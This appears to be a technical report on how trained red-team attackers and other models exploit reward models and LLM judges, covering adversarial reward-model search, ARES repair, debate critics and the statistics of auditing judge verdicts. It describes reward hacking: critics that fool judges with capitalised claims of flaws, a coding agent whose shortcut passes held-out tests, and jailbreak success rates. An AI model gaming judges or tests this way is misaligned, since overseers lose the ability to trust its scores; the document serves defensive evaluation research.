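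$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $T$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to ordinary answers to the same prompt, $\lambda$ is a weight, usually greater than 1, and $C$ is large enough that answers scoring below $T$ always get a lower reward than the rest. Both reward models' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The large weight on $R_2$ favours answers that $R_2$ scores low. A plain measure of disagreement would also reward answers that one model rates good and the other excellent. With equal weights on the two models, the attack's success rate fell from 93% to 16%, and without the threshold $T$ it fell to zero.

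The search found errors in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. People agreed that the reward model had scored the worse answer higher in 79% to 100% of the test pairs. For one reward model, people confirmed the error in 83% of pairs, while the large language model Llama 405B confirmed it in only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that such attacks may also work against language-model judges.

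These answers rarely fooled the other reward models, which seems at odds with Jev and the safety classifiers sharing half of their misses. The method partly explains the difference, because it searches for answers that a second reward model rejects. It therefore can't find errors that both models share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

The same experiment helps explain why disagreement works poorly as a penalty. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 for answers that the search had produced, but only −0.05 for ordinary answers. Disagreement was therefore a good guide to errors when it was extreme, but it was almost useless for predicting the quality of typical answers.

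### Labels, rounds and side effects

Bukharin and colleagues retrained the reward model by pairing each answer that had fooled it with an ordinary one and training it to score the ordinary one higher. Nobody had to label these pairs, since the search nearly always produced bad answers.

A red team can't safely label an attempt unsuccessful just because its judges disagree. The attempt may be a false positive, or it may expose a new kind of failure that one judge doesn't recognise. Labelling every such attempt unsuccessful would teach the judge to reject the attacker's most useful discoveries. People or an exact check would have to decide these cases, and the sample should also include some attempts on which the judges agree, because they can make the same mistake.

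Two rounds of about 1,000 pairs each were enough to make the reward model resist further attacks by the same method. In a setup with real preference data, chat models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In a second setup, which used a larger reward model in place of people, the chat model's peak quality improved only slightly. The main benefit was that quality no longer collapsed later in training.

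These gains required three times as much computing, 672 GPU hours instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 fooling answers made the resulting chat model worse, perhaps because the answers were too similar. A red team that labels thousands of examples of one false positive may run into the same problem.

### Repairing the model and its judge together

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looks for cases where a reward model would fail to correct a model's unsafe reply. One language model writes deceptive requests by combining a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, then writes a harmful answer and a safe answer to each. ARES then tests how the model under repair responds and whether the reward model gives harmful text a high score.

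| The model's own reply | Reward model's score for harmful text | What ARES repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | High | The reward model |
| Harmful | Low | The model |
| Harmful | High | Both |

Each time a combination exposes a failure, the system raises its sampling weight for later requests by up to 40%, with a cap so that no single combination dominates.

ARES repairs the reward model first and then uses it to train the target model. In the opposite order, the unrepaired reward model would keep rewarding unsafe replies during training. The new training data for the reward model also includes general examples of helpful answers and harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. Without them, the reward model could learn to treat anything resembling an attack as harmful. Liang and colleagues report that the target model became safer on several benchmarks and kept its general abilities.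 They tested the method on a target model with 1.7 billion parameters and a reward model with 4 billion.

ARES relies on further judges to find these failures. ShieldGemma removes requests it classifies as harmless, and another language model rates how harmful the replies are. ShieldGemma missed about half of the harmful requests in Guo and colleagues' test. If it misses as many here, it removes many of the attacks that the repair should cover.

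Overrating harm is a more damaging error for an attacker's judge than underrating it, so the harmless examples that ARES adds to prevent side effects would be among the most important training data. It still makes sense to repair the judge before training the attacker further.

### Giving the judge a critic

A developer can also keep the same judge and give it more information. In a 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained one model to solve mathematics problems and an opponent to criticise its solutions. A language-model judge read the whole exchange and decided whether the solution was correct. After training, they kept only the first model's initial answer.

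Without the critic, the judge's scores kept rising while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked higher and levelled off. The debate closed about 45% of the gap between the peak accuracy from training on the judge's reward alone and the peak from training on the correct answers.

However, the critic learned to fool the judge too. It wrote in bold and capitals that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Accuracy collapsed in early runs without a limit on the length of the critic's visible criticism. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that the limit may also cut off legitimate criticism.

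In attacker training, the critic could argue that an apparent success was not real, for example because the reply doesn't address the goal or its instructions can't work. This would target false positives, including those the judge is confident about, which a router would never send to a stronger judge. But a critic that persuades the judge with confident but wrong arguments would cause false negatives and steer the attacker away from real weaknesses. Nobody has tested this on attackers.

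### What a new judge does to a training run

Retraining a judge, or switching to a provider's new version, changes what every later reward means. Suppose an attacker's average reward drops from 0.30 to 0.20 when the judge changes. The new judge may be rejecting false positives that the old one accepted, or it may be missing real failures, and the reward curve can't distinguish the two. Rescoring a stored sample of old attempts with the new judge separates the effect of the new judge from any progress by the attacker.

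Retraining a reward model can also shift its arbitrary zero point, and as Xu and colleagues point out, preference data allow a different zero for each prompt. A higher average score for one goal may therefore not reflect better attacks. GRPO cancels the shift only if the same version of the model scored the whole group. If four equally good attempts score 0.6 under the old version and four score 0.5 under the new one, the first four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. For the same reason, stored attempts that the trainer reuses and lists of the best attacks so far need new scores after retraining.

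Thresholds also need checking, as Lee and colleagues had to do when Jev moved from version 1.13.0 to 1.14.0. Rescoring all 4,324 test items cost 14 US cents, and the two versions agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of the items in each dataset. The new version made 29 confident misses, down from 30, and neither version made any confident false alarms.

The old threshold of 0.93 still met the 95% accuracy rule under the new version, so they kept it. Choosing a new threshold would have lowered it to 0.86 based on only one or two calibration examples, and Jev would have kept more doubtful verdicts. They recommend repeating the tests on stored replies after every update and training again with the new version to see whether missed harm rises. A completely different judge also needs a new threshold and human audit.

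A judge that passes tests on stored replies may still have new weaknesses. In Lyu and colleagues' mathematics runs, fine-tuning made a judge more accurate, but the model in training exploited it more often. A model that could no longer use one trick also soon switched to another. An attacker could likewise switch tricks after each repair to the judge, so a developer should keep the old errors in the judge's training data, as Bukharin and colleagues did, and label a fresh sample of high-scoring attempts soon after every change.

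## How to test whether a new reward finds more real failures

To test whether an ensemble or another new reward helps an attacker find more real failures, a developer has to train attackers that differ only in their reward and have people check what each one found.

The closest published comparison is *SeekJudge* (2026), which trains the same computer-use model with different reward judges and also scores every training attempt with a rule-based check. With CUAJudge as the reward, the pass rate according to that judge rose by an average of 30.1 percentage points in 75 steps, while the rule-based pass rate rose by 5.1. With the paper's own judge, the pass rate according to the judge rose by 13.7 points and the rule-based rate by 9.5, nearly twice the rule-based gain with CUAJudge. Few red-team goals have a rule-based check, so people usually have to supply the reference labels.

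### Setting up the comparison

Each arm of the comparison trains the same attacker against the same target, with the same goals and budget. One arm uses a single judge. Each of the others uses either the mean of several judges' scores, the minimum of those scores, an uncertainty penalty, or routing to a stronger judge. The target's weights stay fixed, because a target that learned from the attacks would end up different in each arm. The developer uses a separate set of goals to tune settings such as the size of the penalty, and puts equal effort into tuning every arm.

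Two more arms help rule out simpler explanations. One is a single judge with a higher threshold, since the minimum across judges might do better only because it is stricter. The other is the untrained attacker with the same number of attempts, since repetition alone can produce a high success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent unmodified harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. They also criticise a published comparison that gave one attack method 392 tries per request and the other only one try. A method that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

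Each arm also needs several random seeds. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker three times, changing only the seed, which also determined the training goals. The overall success rates during training were 33.5%, 17.3% and 25.2%. The target was learning too, which may have added to the variation. If arms varied this much, three runs per arm would give a 95% interval of about ±18 points for the difference between two arms. Lyu and colleagues' mathematics runs used the same starting model for every judge with a given seed, which should remove some of this variation.

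A held-out judge from another model family scores attempts from every checkpoint, and people review samples from early, middle and late in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics, using the average score from four language models, including the model being trained, as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, then declined while the reward kept rising, so a check only at the end would have missed the better checkpoint. Reviewers should see the goal and the exchange, but not which experimental arm or checkpoint produced it, or any judge's verdict.

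### What to count

The most useful outcome to measure is the number of distinct confirmed failures per unit of budget. A failure is confirmed if the reward judge or panel counts the attempt as a success and a reviewer agrees.

Suppose an attacker trained on a single judge has a reported success rate of 62% and a precision of 45%, while one trained on an ensemble has a rate of 41% and a precision of 80%. Multiplying each rate by its precision, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, gives real success rates of 27.9% and 32.8%. Despite its lower reported rate, the attacker trained on the ensemble finds more real failures per 1,000 attempts (328 instead of 279) and fewer false ones (82 instead of 341).

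The 4.9-point difference is still uncertain if the precision figures come from small samples. With 96 reviewed successes per arm, its 95% interval runs from about −2 to +12 points. Detecting a difference this large with 80% probability would take about 400 reviews per arm, even with no variation between seeds.

The budget should include the reviewers' time. If an attempt costs 1 cent with the single judge and 2 cents with the ensemble, the single judge finds more real failures per dollar of computing. But if people check every reported success at $1 each, a confirmed failure costs $2.26 with the single judge and $1.31 with the ensemble.

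Counting distinct failures stops an attacker from scoring well by repeating one discovery. Reviewers can group confirmed failures by what the target did wrong and which weakness the attack used. The developer should compare the number of groups over the same number of attempts in each arm, because more attempts usually produce more kinds of failure.

An automated measure can supplement the grouping. Tava used the output of a sentence encoder to measure the average distance $d_b$ between attacks written for the same goal $b$:

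$$\text{diversity retention} = \frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained attacker})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained attacker})}$$

After 24 updates, the three attackers retained 61% to 63% of their original diversity, and their first-try success rates against a frozen target had risen by 58 to 81 points. In two of the runs, diversity rose before it fell, peaking in one at 1.66 times its starting value. The same HarmBench classifier supplied the reward and measured success, so the results don't show how many of the extra successes were real.

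An attacker's range of attacks can narrow even if it isn't exploiting the judge. In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava traces the narrowing to rewarding only success. Attacks similar to earlier successes worked 10 to 15 points more often than attacks similar to earlier failures, so training kept favoring them. When Padmakumar and colleagues added a diversity term to the reward, some runs improved, but others collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

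### Correcting the success rate

Confirmed failures leave out the real ones that the judge missed. As in the earlier precision formula, the observed success rate is $\text{TPR}\cdot\theta + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\theta)$, with $\theta$ now standing for the true failure rate. Solving for $\theta$ gives the standard correction for an imperfect test, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

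The table applies it to the two attackers, using invented error rates that match the precision figures above.

| | Single judge | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Observed success rate | 62% | 41% |
| TPR and FPR on the attacker's current outputs | 90% and 49.4% | 75% and 14.6% |
| Corrected rate | 31.0% | 43.7% |
| TPR and FPR measured before training | 90% and 5% | 75% and 2% |
| Corrected rate using the old figures | 67% | 53% |

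The ensemble's attacker causes more real failures than the single judge's, but the ensemble also misses more of them. Its missed failures make up 10.9% of all attempts, compared with 3.1% for the single judge. Using the error rates from before training reverses the ranking and moves the single judge's estimate further from the truth, from 62% to 67%. Both error rates therefore need new estimates from the attacker's current outputs.

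Each arm also needs its own estimates of the judge's TPR and FPR. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two targets both fail on 50% of attempts and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the judge is expected to label 60% of attempts as successful on the first target and 46% on the second. These figures imply a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first target, and 76% and 16% on the second.

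*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's verdicts with the same error rates for both models can badly distort a comparison. On biology questions from an exam benchmark, one model was 4.8 points more accurate than another. One judge's raw verdicts put the better model 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction widened that gap to 33 points. The difference between the judge's TPR and FPR was only 0.09 on the better model's answers, compared with 0.38 on the other's. The correction divides by this difference, so a small value magnifies any mistake in the estimated rates.

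### How many human labels the correction needs

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval for the corrected rate. If the judge has scored a very large number of attempts, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{(1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

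where $m_1$ is the number of human-labelled real failures and $m_0$ the number of other labelled attempts. With 100 of each, the margins for the two arms in the table would be about ±17 and ±9 points. Labelling 200 random attempts and ignoring the judge would give margins of about ±6 and ±7.

This also holds beyond the invented numbers. Under the condition that Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive, a judge that is equally accurate on real failures and other attempts must be more than about 85% accurate before the correction can beat human labels alone. At 90% accuracy, the correction helps only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%, which excludes most robust targets. On real preferences between chatbot answers, their intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges they tested on that task beat human labels alone.

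Prediction-powered inference uses the judge differently. People label a random sample of attempts, and the judge's verdicts then adjust for how that sample differs from the full set:

$$\hat\theta = \text{human rate in sample} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate overall} - \text{judge's rate in sample})$$

Suppose the single judge counts 62% of all attempts as successes. In a sample of 300 attempts, it counts 60% as successes, and people find that 29% are real failures. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 31%. A refinement called PPI++ chooses $\lambda$ to minimise the variance, so a poor judge has little influence. With the current error rates in the table, $\lambda$ would be about 0.37 for the single judge, and the estimate would be 29.7%. The judge's verdicts would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 15% in the single-judge arm and 37% in the ensemble arm.

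*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds PPI++ more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen correction. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ put the correct model ahead with both judges tested, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 and 13.7 points when the true lead was 4.8. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used prediction-powered inference to rank models with human-verified labels for only 5% of the data. On two benchmarks, these rankings had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.79 with the true rankings.

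*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions assume earlier results don't influence which cases people label. For an attacker in training, the simplest way to satisfy this assumption is to draw a random sample of predetermined size from each checkpoint.

### Auditing a sample

Estimating a precision near 50% to within ±10 points requires about 96 randomly chosen successes, since $1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 / 0.1^2 \approx 96$. Halving the margin requires four times as many.

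Reviewing only the attempts that the judges marked as successes won't show which real failures they missed, so the developer should also sample rejected attempts and cases where the judges disagree. Here is a hypothetical audit of 10,000 attempts from the ensemble's arm.

| Who counts a success | Attempts | Reviewed | Real failures in sample | Estimated real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble and held-out judge | 3,300 | 100 | 93 | 3,069 |
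| Ensemble only | 800 | 100 | 26 | 208 |
| Held-out judge only | 900 | 100 | 70 | 630 |
| Neither | 5,000 | 100 | 9 | 450 |

The last column scales each sample up to the size of its group. It adds up to 4,357 real failures, or 43.6% of attempts, with a margin of about ±3.4 points, compared with ±4.9 for a simple random sample of 400. Without this weighting, the failure rate would appear to be 49.5% and the ensemble's precision 59.5% instead of 80%, because the audit deliberately includes many disagreements. In Lyu and colleagues' audit of their answer checker, weighting raised its agreement with a blind human review from 97.5% (195 of 200 answers) to 99.7%.

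*CleanScore* (2026) recommends reviewing more attempts from groups that are large or whose labels vary a lot, and setting the number for each group after a pilot but before anyone sees the final results. In the table, the group that neither judge flagged accounts for two-thirds of the uncertainty. Even if reviewers found no real failures among 100 attempts from that group, up to about 3% of the group, or 150 attempts, could still be real failures that both judges missed.

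Judges can miss many real failures. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares a panel of three evaluators with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts. The panel wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failed attempts but missed 23.6% of the successful ones, and 33% of the successful ones in biology. The human labellers were not subject experts. They then re-examined only the cases where they disagreed with the panel, so they couldn't catch mistakes they shared with it.

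A developer should also report how closely the reviewers agree. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026), two people labelled 60 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed on 52 of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.746. The paper also reports how many disagreements needed adjudication. If the better reward depends on whose labels the developer uses, the comparison is inconclusive.

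### When the held-out judge makes the same mistakes

A held-out judge gives a misleading result if it shares errors with the reward judges. Suppose it checks only the attempts that each arm's reward counts as successes, and it confirms 90% of the real successes. The table shows the share of all attempts it would confirm for different rates of accepting false successes.

| False successes that the held-out judge accepts | Single judge's attacker | Ensemble's attacker |
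|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26.8% | 29.9% |
| 80% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| Human review, for comparison | 27.9% | 32.8% |

The held-out judge ranks the arms correctly if it shares few errors with the training judges. If it shares many, it makes the attacker trained against a single judge look much better than it is and counts most of that attacker's false successes as real.

The audit can measure how often the held-out judge repeats the ensemble's mistakes. In the invented sample, the judge accepted 28% of the ensemble's false positives but only 5.6% of the other attempts that weren't real failures. Its ordinary false positive rate would therefore badly understate the problem.

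Exact checks can share blind spots too. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports three cases in which a coding agent's shortcut passed both the visible and held-out tests because neither set covered the situations where the shortcut failed. Two held-out judges don't guarantee a correct answer either, as *Jev-as-a-Reward* showed. *BAITBENCH* (2026) sensibly describes its extra judge as a robustness check, "not ground truth".

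### Warning signs during training

Several patterns should prompt an early human review, although each has an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | It may mean judge exploitation | It may also mean | What to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training reward rises while the held-out judge's success rate stays flat | The attacker is finding the reward judge's false positives | The held-out judge misses a new kind of failure, or the reward pays for near misses | Successes that only the reward judge counts |
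| Successes collapse into one style | That style fools the judge | The attacker has found a real weakness and keeps using it | A random sample of that style |
| The judges disagree less while precision falls | The attacker has found an error they share | Real failures have become rarer, for example because the target changed | Unanimous successes |

Eisenstein and colleagues saw a more severe version of the first pattern when training on preferences. The score from a separate, larger evaluator fell while the training objective improved. This happened most often with single reward models.

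The last sign is the easiest to miss because falling disagreement among the judges looks like progress, but even a small review can reveal a severe problem. If a developer reviews 20 randomly chosen attacks that every judge marked successful and none is a real success, probably fewer than 14% of all such attacks are real successes. The developer should then stop the run before training reinforces the error.
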